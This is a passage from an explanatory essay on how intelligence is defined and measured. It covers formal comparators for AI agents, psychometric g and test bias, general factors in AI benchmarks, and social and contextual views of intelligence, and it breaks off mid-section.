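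The theorem can fail when agents are compared by average reward. Suppose even and odd environments have equal weight. A earns 4 in even environments and 9 in odd ones, B earns 9 in even environments and 4 in odd ones, and A′ and B′ earn 5 everywhere. A and B each average 6.5, so each beats A′ and B′. But their team uses A in even environments and B in odd ones, so it earns 4 everywhere, while the team of A′ and B′ earns 5. Alexander left open whether the theorem holds for universal intelligence.

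Unlike the members of most human teams, the members of these teams never work together. Alexander also considers teams that wait until A and B would act differently, then use any rule to choose which one to follow. Such a team is always exactly as intelligent as one of its members. This is strange for a theory of general intelligence, because if A excels in even-numbered environments and B in odd-numbered ones, their team excels in both, yet the comparator rates it no higher than whichever member does well in the half that decides the vote. Alexander calls his comparators a "rather monolithic approximation" of real-world intelligence.

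### Agents that stop when satisfied

Alexander also considers, for any agent A, a second agent that acts like A until its total reward reaches some target and then skips every turn. Skipping gives zero reward. If no environment gives negative rewards, A cannot be less intelligent than the second agent, because continuing can never lower A's total.

Stopping early can even be harmless. Suppose no single reward exceeds 1, and B would be just as intelligent if it stopped at a total reward of 10. Then in a decisive set of environments B earns less than 11. A more intelligent agent can therefore stop at 11 and still be more intelligent than B.

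Punishments change this. With a target of 1, the satisfied agent may keep its 1 in an environment where A goes on to lose 3 and finishes with −2. In another environment, A may go on to earn 10. Whether A is more intelligent than its satisfied version depends on which kind of environment is decisive. Alexander concludes that when environments can punish, a comparison of intelligence ought to depend on people's aversion to risk. He treats the ultrafilter as a single setting for this and other choices, such as how much to discount later rewards. The comparator can therefore reflect people's values, but only if the person who chooses the ultrafilter supplies them.

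### Emotion, charm and people

Alexander anticipates the objection that his definition leaves out emotional intelligence. He replies that he means it only for judging a general-purpose AI on emotionless tasks. Emotions, beliefs and understanding count only to the extent that they help an agent earn reward.

The mathematics does not enforce this restriction, which describes the intended use. Alexander shows how to compare chess players by listing chess programs and making two environments from each, one for playing white and one for playing black, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Someone could instead list simulated customers and reward each sale. The same definition would then rank agents as salespeople, and charm would help them win. To exclude charm, someone has to leave such environments out of the electorate or choose an ultrafilter under which their votes do not count.

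When the rewards in some environments depend on pleasing someone and the rewards in others don't, one of the two groups is decisive. An agent's performance in the other group has no effect on its ranking. The comparator therefore can't treat charm as a minor part of intelligence, whereas a weighted average can.

Alexander doesn't explain why applying the definition to people could be dangerous, but he gives a reason it fits them poorly. His agents are fixed rules that start over in every environment, whereas a chess player gets better or worse from one game to the next. A person also can't forget one test before taking another. A verdict about two people would also depend on an electorate that somebody had chosen, which wouldn't be clear from the statement that one was more intelligent.

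### Ultrafilters that nobody can write down

Two electorates can disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent. Alexander counts this in favour of his approach, because different electorates may measure different types of intelligence. But the definition alone then doesn't determine which agent is more intelligent, because it provides a family of comparators and someone still has to choose one.

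Choosing a free ultrafilter is hard. If A wins in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one, a free ultrafilter must rank one of them higher, but the four conditions give no reason to prefer either. It also determines the winner for every other way of dividing the environments. Eastaugh explains that proving free ultrafilters exist requires adding some form of the axiom of choice to the usual axioms of set theory. The axiom of choice asserts that certain sets exist without showing how to construct them. No one can exhibit a free ultrafilter, so no one can fully specify any of Alexander's non-dictatorial comparators. Alexander suggests that this partly vindicates scholars who think intelligence is impossible to define.

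The obstacle is smaller if fewer sets of voters count. Mihara's *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* gives a concrete rule without a dictator and shows how to calculate its results with an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can. According to Eastaugh, Mihara considers only sets of voters that a program can recognise. This restriction may not help Alexander much, because no program can decide in general which of two endless sequences of rewards has the larger total.

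Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, answer a similar complaint by noting that nobody can compute universal intelligence either. They also describe a case where an ultrafilter improves on universal intelligence. In their Garden of Eden, an agent starts with a reward of 1 and loses it permanently if it ever takes a forbidden action. One agent takes that action with probability 1% on each turn, and another with probability 99%. Over infinitely many turns, both lose the reward with probability 1, so both have a value of 0. With a contrived reference machine, their results in all other environments cancel out, so both agents have a universal intelligence of 0.

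After 100 turns, however, the first agent still has about a 37% chance of keeping the reward, while the second has almost none. Alexander and Pedersen replace the final score with the sequence of scores after each turn and treat each turn as a vote for the agent with the higher score. The more careful agent leads after every turn, so it wins whichever free ultrafilter they choose.

### Changing the formal framework

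A verdict might also depend on details of the formal framework, which researchers often treat as unimportant. In their paper on invariance, Alexander and Pedersen compare four frameworks that differ only in whether agents can act at random and whether environments can. To move from one framework to another, they convert agents into the new framework and the new framework's environments back into the old one. The conversion must preserve which of two agents does better. For example, a framework that allows only even-numbered rewards is equivalent to one that allows all whole numbers, because a simple wrapper can double or halve the rewards.

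They prove that any such conversion preserves the comparator's verdicts, provided that the ultrafilter is also converted. But only five of the 12 possible conversions between their four frameworks exist, and no two frameworks can be converted into each other. No conversion exists in either direction between a framework without chance, as in Alexander's original proposal, and one that allows chance on both sides, as in Legg and Hutter's.

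The reason is that chance allows expected rewards between whole numbers. If an agent earns 0 in one environment and 1 in another, random mixtures of the two can give it expected rewards of 0.1, 0.11, 0.111 and so on, which rise forever but stay below 0.5. Without chance, and with whole-number rewards, every total is a whole number, so totals cannot rise forever below a fixed limit. Alexander and Pedersen do not know whether the result would hold if rewards could be fractions. They prove only that a conversion is enough to preserve the verdicts, so the verdicts might stay the same without one.

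### A knowing agent in an empty room

A different proposal removes the environment. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) imagines an agent in an empty room, with no stimulus or rewards, that can only list facts it knows. He measures its intelligence by the ordinals it can recognise. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on to ω · 2, and much later ω².

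Computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that ends without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints that program stands for 1, and one that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. In general, a program stands for the smallest ordinal larger than those of all the programs it prints. A short loop that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever therefore stands for ω. Adding 1 repeatedly soon becomes routine, and getting much further requires noticing the pattern and writing a program that jumps past it. Alexander conjectures that each such jump takes more intelligence than the one before.

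An agent's level is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it knows a program. An agent that knew programs only for 0, 1 and 2 would have level 3. Alexander assumes that everything the agent knows is true, that it knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, and that a computer could list its knowledge. He admits that there is probably no single way to order agents by intelligence, and compares his measure to IQ in this respect.

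His main theorem is that if A knows B's code and knows that B is truthful, A has a higher level than B. A can use the code to write a program that prints every program B knows to stand for an ordinal. Because A knows that B is truthful, A knows that all of these programs do stand for ordinals, and therefore that its new program does too. The new program's ordinal is B's level, which is larger than every ordinal B knows a program for. Since A knows a program for B's level, A's own level must be higher. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so there is no endless chain of agents in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next.

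Alexander takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. A designer would presumably know its creation's code and ensure that it believed no mathematical falsehoods. The theorem would then imply that the creation is less intelligent than its designer. The argument requires the designer to know that everything its creation believes about these matters is true, which is a much stronger condition than having built and tested it. Alexander allows an exception for two designers who each write part of the code and keep that part secret from the other.

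To apply the measure to less idealised agents, Alexander suggests ordering them to state every fact they know in a certain formal language and then cutting off their senses. He acknowledges that the measure would not apply to an agent that responded with falsehoods out of spite, or with angry demands to have its senses back. Isolating an agent also doesn't remove the influence of its past. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent knows that ε₀, which is far larger than ω², is an ordinal because a mathematics professor it trusts said so. It gets the same credit for ε₀ as an agent that worked it out alone.

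## Intelligence as what different mental tests share

Psychologists measure intelligence in people whose schooling and upbringing they cannot control. To keep unwanted influences out of the score, they give everyone the same tasks under the same conditions. They then use statistics to separate what many tests have in common from what is specific to each. In the tradition Charles Spearman began, general intelligence is the common part.

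The French psychologist Alfred Binet developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905. Its 30 short tasks included counting coins, comparing weights and remembering digits, and examiners compared each child's results with those of children of the same age. The intelligence quotient, or IQ, was originally a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a 10-year-old who performed like a typical 12-year-old had an IQ of 120. Test makers now set the population's average at 100 and, in the United States, the standard deviation at 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. Legg and Hutter did not want this kind of score for machines, because an IQ only compares someone with a group, and the group of machines keeps changing.

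### Spearman's g

In 1904 Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that every test measures a general factor, g, plus something specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If g is all that two tests share, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on g, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a puzzle test 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. A psychologist sees only these three correlations but can calculate the loadings from them. The product of the two correlations that involve vocabulary, 0.56 × 0.48, contains the vocabulary loading twice and each of the other loadings once. Dividing by 0.42 removes the other loadings,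 so the vocabulary loading is √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8. Its square, 0.64, is the share of the variation in vocabulary scores that g accounts for.

Checking the theory takes at least four tests, because almost any three positive correlations fit some set of loadings. If a fourth test has a loading of 0.5, it correlates with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if g is the only common influence, multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives the same result each time. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. If the fourth test also involved numbers, it would correlate with arithmetic at more than 0.35 and the products would no longer match.

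Factor analysis extends this reasoning to dozens of tests. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single component, g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, and cites a finding that the g factors from separately constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. This is good evidence that g does not depend much on who chose the tests, as long as each set is varied. If one test favours people who know about gardening, that advantage mostly ends up in the part of the variation specific to that test.

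### Influences common to every test

An influence that affects all the tests becomes part of g. Suppose that familiarity with testing also raises scores and is unrelated to ability. If ability has loadings of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.48 on the three tests, and familiarity has loadings of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.36, then vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.64 × 0.56 + 0.48 × 0.42 = 0.56, as before. The other two correlations are also unchanged. The analysis again produces one factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, although familiarity accounts for 36% of that factor's variance. Familiarity alone, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, would produce the same correlations.

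Charm could contribute to g in the same way. One examiner often gives a whole set of tests face to face, and must use judgement to mark some of the answers, such as definitions of words. If the examiner likes the person and marks generously throughout, several scores rise together.

The common factor might not be a single thing. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, which is a statistical regularity, from psychological g, a mental capacity that would explain the regularity. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the regularity can arise without the capacity. If a mind has 100 small, independent processes and each test draws on 50 of them at random, any two tests will share about 25 processes. Their scores will then correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5, although no process is involved in every test. Another theory, mutualism, is that abilities help one another grow, as when reading improves vocabulary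 and vocabulary makes reading easier. Under either theory, g is a summary of a person's abilities rather than an ability itself.

### Defences against bias

Fixed administration means every examiner uses the same instructions, time limits and marking rules. This reduces differences between examiners, and testers can detect any that remain by having two examiners mark the same answers. It does not reduce differences that test-takers bring with them.

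Culture-reduced tests are designed to remove some of those differences. In John Raven's progressive matrices, each problem shows a pattern of shapes, and the test-taker picks the shape that continues it. The problems use no words and need little knowledge. Legg and Hutter say Raven's tests have some of the highest loadings on g. If two groups differ greatly on a verbal test but hardly at all on Raven's, language probably explains much of the verbal gap. But a person who has never worked with diagrams or multiple-choice questions may still be at a disadvantage.

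Measurement invariance means that people of equal ability have the same expected score whatever group they belong to. Psychologists check for it by fitting the factor model to each group and comparing the results. Suppose each unit of ability adds 2 points to the expected arithmetic score in two groups, but the score starts from 10 points in the first group and 7 in the second. The second group's expected score is then three points lower at the same ability, so the test is biased against that group. The check can detect this if the other tests show no such gap. But suppose three tests give 2, 3 and 4 points for each unit of ability, and unfamiliarity with testing lowers one group's scores on them by 2, 3 and 4 points respectively. The scores are the same as if that group had one unit less ability, so the check does not detect the bias.

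Testers look for bias in a single question by comparing how people from different groups with the same total score answered it, which is called checking for differential item functioning. For example, an arithmetic question might be about sailing, and among people who got 20 of 30 questions right, 70% of those from a coastal town and 50% of those from an inland town might answer it correctly. The odds of a correct answer would be 70 to 30, or 2.33, for the coastal group and 50 to 50, or 1, for the inland group. The odds ratio of 2.33 would be a reason to review the question, since both groups did equally well overall. But if inland people were at the same disadvantage on every question, their total scores would fall too, and matching people by total score would hide the bias.

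The remaining defence is to check whether scores predict anything outside the test. Binet's test predicted children's school performance, and Krakauer cites evidence that g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. Skill at taking tests is unlikely to explain all of this. But the same unwanted influence may affect both the score and the outcome. Schools also give tests, so skill at taking them may improve school results, and a person who charms an examiner may also charm an employer. Prediction is therefore better evidence that a score is useful than that it measures only intelligence.

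### Score gains over generations

Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the 20th century, a trend that psychologists call the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Pietschnig and Voracek, in *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), combined studies covering 1909 to 2013 and estimated an average gain of 2.8 IQ points per decade. At that rate, an average score in 1950 would be an IQ of about 86 by the standards of 2000.

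The gains were about 4.1 points per decade on tests of fluid reasoning, such as Raven's matrices, and about 2.1 points on tests of acquired knowledge. Scores changed most on the tests designed to depend least on culture, so removing words and school knowledge from a test does not remove the influence of the social environment.

The trend has since reversed in some places. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bratsberg and Rogeberg found both a rise and a later fall in scores between brothers among Norwegian military conscripts. Brothers have the same parents, so changes in which families have more children cannot explain the rise or the fall.

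The gains do not necessarily mean that g rose. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) compared generations in five data sets and found that invariance generally failed. Scores on some tests had risen too much relative to others for a rise in the common factors to explain the differences. In this case the statistical check detected an environmental influence because the influence affected the tests unequally.

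### Test motivation and a retracted estimate

Effort could also raise every score at once. In 2011 the psychologist Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined the results of experiments in which people received rewards for good scores. They estimated that the rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly ten IQ points. If that estimate is right, a low score might often mean that someone hadn't tried.

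The authors retracted the paper in May 2025. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) explains that their analysis included a 1978 experiment by Stephen Breuning, which another journal had retracted because of concerns about its data. Removing the experiment lowered the estimate and revealed strong signs of publication bias, the tendency for journals to publish positive results more often than negative ones. *Is Trying Harder Enough?* (Bates, 2025) quotes the retraction notice's corrected estimate of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The authors retracted the whole paper, although its longitudinal part did not use Breuning's data.

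Bates also ran two new experiments, with 500 and 1,237 adults who took short paper-folding tests online. After the first test, Bates offered half of them £2 for improving their score by at least one question. Everyone then said how hard they would try on the second test. The offer increased intended effort in both experiments, but neither showed a significant effect of effort on scores. The estimated effect of one standard deviation of extra effort was 0.04 standard deviations in the smaller experiment and 0.27 in the larger one.

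His conclusion that effort does not raise scores goes further than his data. The interval for the larger experiment runs from −0.07 to 0.62, which allows for a substantial effect. His participants were also paid volunteers who were probably trying already, so the results may not apply to a bored child or a pupil who refuses to cooperate.

Another of his findings casts doubt on older studies that asked people about their effort after a test. Among 393 adults, effort reported afterwards correlated with scores at 0.24, but effort reported beforehand correlated at only 0.03. People seem to judge how hard they tried partly by how well the test went.

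### Emotional ability and g

If understanding other people is part of g, a definition of intelligence based on g cannot leave it out. Many psychologists now use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which arranges abilities in three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge and visual processing in the middle, and many narrow skills at the bottom. Emotional intelligence was not on the original list of broad abilities.

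MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, tested whether emotional intelligence is one of the broad abilities below general intelligence (g). They gave 688 students tests of five broad abilities, along with tests of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. A model with emotional intelligence as a sixth broad ability fitted the data adequately. Emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.80 on g, so in this model g accounts for about 64% of the differences between people in emotional intelligence. A model with eight correlated factors and no g also fitted, so the data do not show which model is right.

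Other research suggests that emotional intelligence tests measure little beyond general ability. According to *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence?* (2021), only the part on regulating emotions has enough reliable variation of its own to justify a separate score. In any case, these tests don't measure charisma, because they ask people to recognise a feeling or choose a good response, not to win anyone over.

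Emotional tests also need an answer key, but the feeling in a face can't be calculated like 7 × 8. The best-known test, the Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), was scored by consensus. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025), which presents a revised version, explains that if 81% of a panel of experts chose an answer, a test-taker who chose it scored 0.81.

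This brings judges back into the measurement. A person who noticed a feeling that only a tenth of the experts had seen would score 0.1, while one who shared a common mistake would do well. Because the method rewards agreement with the panel, it cannot identify anyone who understands emotions better than the panel does. Critics had also found that the original test measured people of low ability more precisely than people of high ability. But the judges set the answer key without meeting the test-takers, so charm could not affect it.

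Eight psychologists from four continents settled the answers to the revised test together. They consulted manuals that summarised published research, discussed their disagreements and discarded questions without a clear answer, which left 153 of the original 159. People still decide what is correct, but they have to justify it with evidence. However, the discarded questions may include ambiguous situations in which skill with people matters most.

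### General factors in AI models

Researchers apply the same method to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Models' rankings on different benchmarks correlate strongly, with a median correlation of 0.73 across the 17 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank in one field is a good predictor of its rank in another.

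In August 2026, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* analysed a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had a score on every benchmark. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and when Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

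Analysing old and new models together makes such factors look stronger. Suppose four old models score (10, 10), (10, 20), (20, 10) and (20, 20) on two benchmarks, and four new models score (80, 80), (80, 90), (90, 80) and (90, 90). Within each generation, scores on the two benchmarks are uncorrelated. Across all eight models they correlate at 0.98, because the new models are better at both.

Several researchers have tried to remove this effect. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor, and adjusting for it lowers the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adjusts for model size instead, which lowers the average correlation across 19 sets of reasoning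 problems from 0.64 to 0.48. A general factor remains after each adjustment, but part of the original factor reflected the models' release date or size.

The number of factors varies from study to study. Zhu found only one using rules for choosing the number, and cites earlier work that found three among 29 models and eight among 60.

The answer depends partly on the statistical rule and partly on which models and benchmarks are sampled. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component and a second component of borderline significance, which separates models that are good at acting as agents from those good at vision and mathematics.

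A single score can leave out useful information even when one factor dominates. Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work. They do not form a factor of their own, but three factors predicted scores on them better than one did. The advantage was modest, and it reversed when Zhu used a different type of prediction method.

The models in a sample are also less independent of one another than people are. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of them modified copies of a few originals. Treating related models as independent makes results look more precise than they are. Hardy and colleagues found support for a general factor together with a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture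 did.

### What a factor across models can mean

A general factor describes how the models in a sample differ from one another. It can rank them and help predict a missing score, but it does not show that any of them is generally intelligent. A dozen weak models could produce as strong a factor as a dozen excellent ones. An ability that all the models had equally would not affect the factor, because it would create no differences between them.

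Finding the factor also doesn't show what causes it. Model size and release date, like a person's schooling, may produce real ability. Zhu makes this point about release date, since later models benefit from better data and training methods. Adjusting for the date shows which models are better than others of their time, not which are most capable.

The factor also does not give capability a natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index of general capability to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The spacing between scores comes from the statistical model's assumptions.

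### Scales based on what tasks demand

A factor depends on which models are tested, so some researchers rate the tasks instead. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents ADeLe, a method that uses 18 rubrics to describe what each question demands. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on ADeLe, lists dimensions such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and "mind modelling and social cognition". A language model rates each question's demand on each dimension from 0 to 5.

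A model's results then form a profile of its abilities. If it usually answers questions at level 2 of logical reasoning, gets about half right at level 3 and usually fails at level 4, its ability on that scale is about 3. Adding other models to the study does not change this number, whereas it could change a factor score. Researchers can use the profile to predict whether the model will succeed on a new question.

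Social cognition has its own scale, so a reader can include it in a judgement of general intelligence or leave it out. The ratings still depend on human judgement, because people wrote the rubrics, and any errors made by the language model that applies the rubrics also affect them. But the ratings are of the test questions, so the manner of the model being tested cannot influence them.

### A definition of AGI from human psychology

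*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, applies the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model to AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The definition covers ten areas, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory and speed, each worth up to 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

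The definition uses psychologists' list of abilities but not g. The total is an equally weighted sum, so it can be calculated for a single model and does not depend on how other models score. But the equal weights are a choice, and the total hides large differences between abilities. GPT-5 scored the full 10% in mathematics and 0% in storing long-term memories.

That profile is a reason to doubt that the human model fits AI. Human abilities correlate, so a person who excels at mathematics can almost always form lasting memories too. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so a single scale of difficulty does not suit both. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) cites research in which models' answers to questionnaires about personality and values did not reproduce the structure found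 in people. This supports the doubt only indirectly, because these questionnaires do not test ability.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its ten areas in advance, so a developer cannot claim success by selecting favourable ones. It also points out that breadth here means covering many areas and does not require coping with new conditions. The definition does not state whether performance with prompting is enough. If a model solves a problem only after a skilled user has worded it carefully, one tester could credit the model with the ability, while another could attribute part of the success to the user.

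## Intelligence as a property of an agent in its social setting

When a model solves a problem only with a skilled user's help, the success may belong to them jointly. Some researchers think that intelligence in general belongs jointly to an agent and its social environment, and that a test that removes the environment's influence therefore leaves out part of what it should measure.

### Agents in contexts

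In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. They argue that this disposition belongs to an "agent-in-context" (the agent together with parts of its surroundings, such as tools, language and other agents) and never to the agent alone.

Barack and Jaegle adapt their main example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. It involves three people with Alzheimer's disease. Otto has to walk from his hotel in Manhattan to a museum. He turns at random, but the street grid limits how lost he can get, and he eventually arrives. Notto carries a notebook of directions and arrives much sooner. Wotto loses his phone while hiking in the woods and can't find his way back to his car. Barack and Jaegle trace these differences to the grid, the notebook and the woods.

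Their argument depends on what a disposition is. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck. If an object doesn't respond under the right conditions and nothing outside it interferes, either it lacks the disposition or we have drawn its boundary in the wrong place. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb only when all three are connected. Similarly, Otto can't navigate without the grid, so the thing that navigates is Otto-in-Manhattan.

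Barack and Jaegle raise a serious objection to this themselves. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. Likewise, Notto might need the notebook to show his intelligence without the notebook being part of it. They answer that a thing belongs to the intelligent system only if it is specific to a type of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it for tennis and mathematics, so oxygen isn't part of the system. They admit that this condition won't settle every case.

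It also has the odd result that a notebook of street directions would be part of the system, but a phone that helped with every kind of task would not. The agent is present in every task too, so Barack and Jaegle have to exempt it by assumption.

Barack and Jaegle conclude that there is no single scale of intelligence. They imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George produces better tools and would do better on a modern aptitude test, but he would do badly on a test of the skills Fred needs. Raising both from infancy in George's world would not settle which of them is more intelligent. Fred succeeded partly because he could submit to authority through a long apprenticeship, and that trait might not help him there. Barack and Jaegle infer that artificial general intelligence, in the strict sense, is impossible.

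They still allow comparisons on a stated measure, such as how often Notto and Otto reach the museum. They would also accept a score like universal intelligence as a measure of one particular task, maximising that score, and would dispute only the word "general". Similarly, a car's average fuel consumption is a fact about the car, but the average depends on which roads someone chooses to include.

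### The Minority Game

In some settings, an agent's success depends largely on the other agents. *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment* (Wakeling and Bak, 2001) simulates the Minority Game, in which 251 agents each choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. Each agent is a small neural network that weakens the connections behind a losing choice, and its memory is the number of past results it can see.

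When one agent had a memory of 3 and the other 250 had a memory of 2, the agent with the longer memory chose correctly about 99.8% of the time. When memories ranged evenly from 1 to 8, agents with longer memories did better, but all of them were right less than half the time and would have done better by tossing coins.

The cause is crowding. When a pattern of past results recurs, the agents that won last time repeat their choice, and about half of the losers switch to join them. The other half of the losers become the new minority, so if a share x of the agents won last time, a share (1 − x)/2 wins now. Starting from 1/2, the winning share goes to 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16, and approaches 1/3. About two-thirds of the agents end up on the losing side together, although they never communicate. An agent with slightly more memory can predict the crowd, but only if few others have the same advantage.

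Wakeling and Bak conclude that one must know an agent's competitors to tell whether it will succeed. They also say that success and intelligence cannot be separated, so it makes no sense to ask whether Albert Einstein or the polar explorer Ernest Shackleton was more intelligent.

Their results support the first conclusion better than the second. Against 250 agents with a memory of 4, an agent with a memory of 8 did no better than a coin toss, because its 48 intermediate neurons were too few to handle 256 possible inputs. Agents with a memory of 5 could beat the same crowd if they had enough neurons. Memory and neurons are properties of the agent, whoever else is playing, and they help explain its results. An observer can therefore describe an agent's abilities separately from its success, even though its score depends on both those abilities and the crowd.

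### The social origin of primate intelligence

Social life may also be the reason primates became intelligent. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, their distinctive mental abilities evolved mainly to handle constant competition and cooperation within the group. Its supporters point out that primate species with relatively large brains tend to live in larger groups. Supporters of a rival hypothesis emphasise the difficulty of finding seasonal food and extracting it from awkward places.

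Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) extended the social hypothesis to culture in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They proposed that humans have special skills for learning from one another, and that children use these to acquire most of their other abilities. This hypothesis predicts that young children should outperform apes only on social tasks, whereas they would be ahead on every kind of task if humans were simply more intelligent in general.

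The researchers gave 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and using a gesture to find a reward.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
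| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The chimpanzees even beat the children at using a stick to reach a reward. Some tasks were easier to pass by guessing, so the percentages for physical tasks cannot be compared with those for social tasks, but the comparison between species fits the cultural hypothesis.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the groups differed in much more than species. The children had grown up in families where people point at things every day, while the apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre. The apes were 3 to 21 years old, and the researchers tested them in cages. In an earlier study of pointing, the two apes that had grown up among people did about as well as the children. Two animals are weak evidence, but *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* similarly reports that most species follow human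 pointing reliably only if they are domesticated or have had intense experience with people.

Upbringing is a confounding factor if the test is meant to compare what the species inherit. But if intelligence is a property of the ape in its setting, the effects of growing up in a sanctuary are part of what the test should measure.

Results from other primates complicate the social hypothesis. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like apes. *The lemur baseline* compares seven species, from mouse lemurs to chimpanzees, and finds differences on the physical tasks but none on the social ones. If social demands drove the differences between primates, we would expect the opposite. However, the social tasks may be a poor test of animals that have little need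 to understand human gestures.

Even proof that intelligence evolved for social purposes would not settle how to define it. An ability that evolved for outwitting rivals may now also be useful for solving puzzles, and if so, a test made of puzzles could measure it.

### The Darwin–Wallace distribution

Some computer scientists accept that society matters and try to build it into a formal measure of intelligence. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) starts from the disappointing finding that early tests inspired by universal intelligence gave people about the same scores as fairly simple learning programs. One possible reason is that randomly generated environments hardly ever contain other agents worth interacting with.

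Adding agents creates a circular problem, because the difficulty of the test then depends on how intelligent they are. In 2011 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed replacing the circle with a series of generations, which they named the Darwin–Wallace distribution:

1. Choose an environment at random, with simpler ones more likely, using the same 2^(−K) weights as universal intelligence.
2. Choose several agents in the same way and put them in the environment. Most will be very simple.
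3. Let them interact, then replace some of them. An agent's chance of replacement depends on the rewards it has earned. Sometimes replace the environment as well.
4. Use the surviving mixture of agents as the starting point for the next generation.

Each generation should be harder to live in than the one before, and its members should be roughly comparable because they have come through the same selection. An agent's social intelligence is then its performance among these agents. Running the whole process looks intractable, so Insa-Cabrera and colleagues experimented with ready-made agents in a small world of nine cells, where one character drops rewards and another drops punishments.

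When tested alone, a simple program that followed the first character earned a reward of slightly more than 0.5 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1. Three learning programs, also tested alone, approached that level after 10,000 steps. When these four programs competed in one world with a random agent and a program that could foresee the next reward, the learners did no better than the random agent. Removing the two strongest competitors barely improved the learners' rewards. When only the three learners competed, two of them approached 0.2 after 100,000 steps.

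The collapse occurred mainly because each learner kept a table of situations, and every additional agent, even a random one, multiplied the number of situations. The opponents' cleverness had little effect. A low score among other agents can therefore reflect a shortage of memory rather than a lack of social skill.

### Subtracting general intelligence

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, therefore looked for environments that isolate social skill. They define social intelligence as an agent's average reward over a set of environments, over the positions it can occupy in each one, and over the possible line-ups of other agents:

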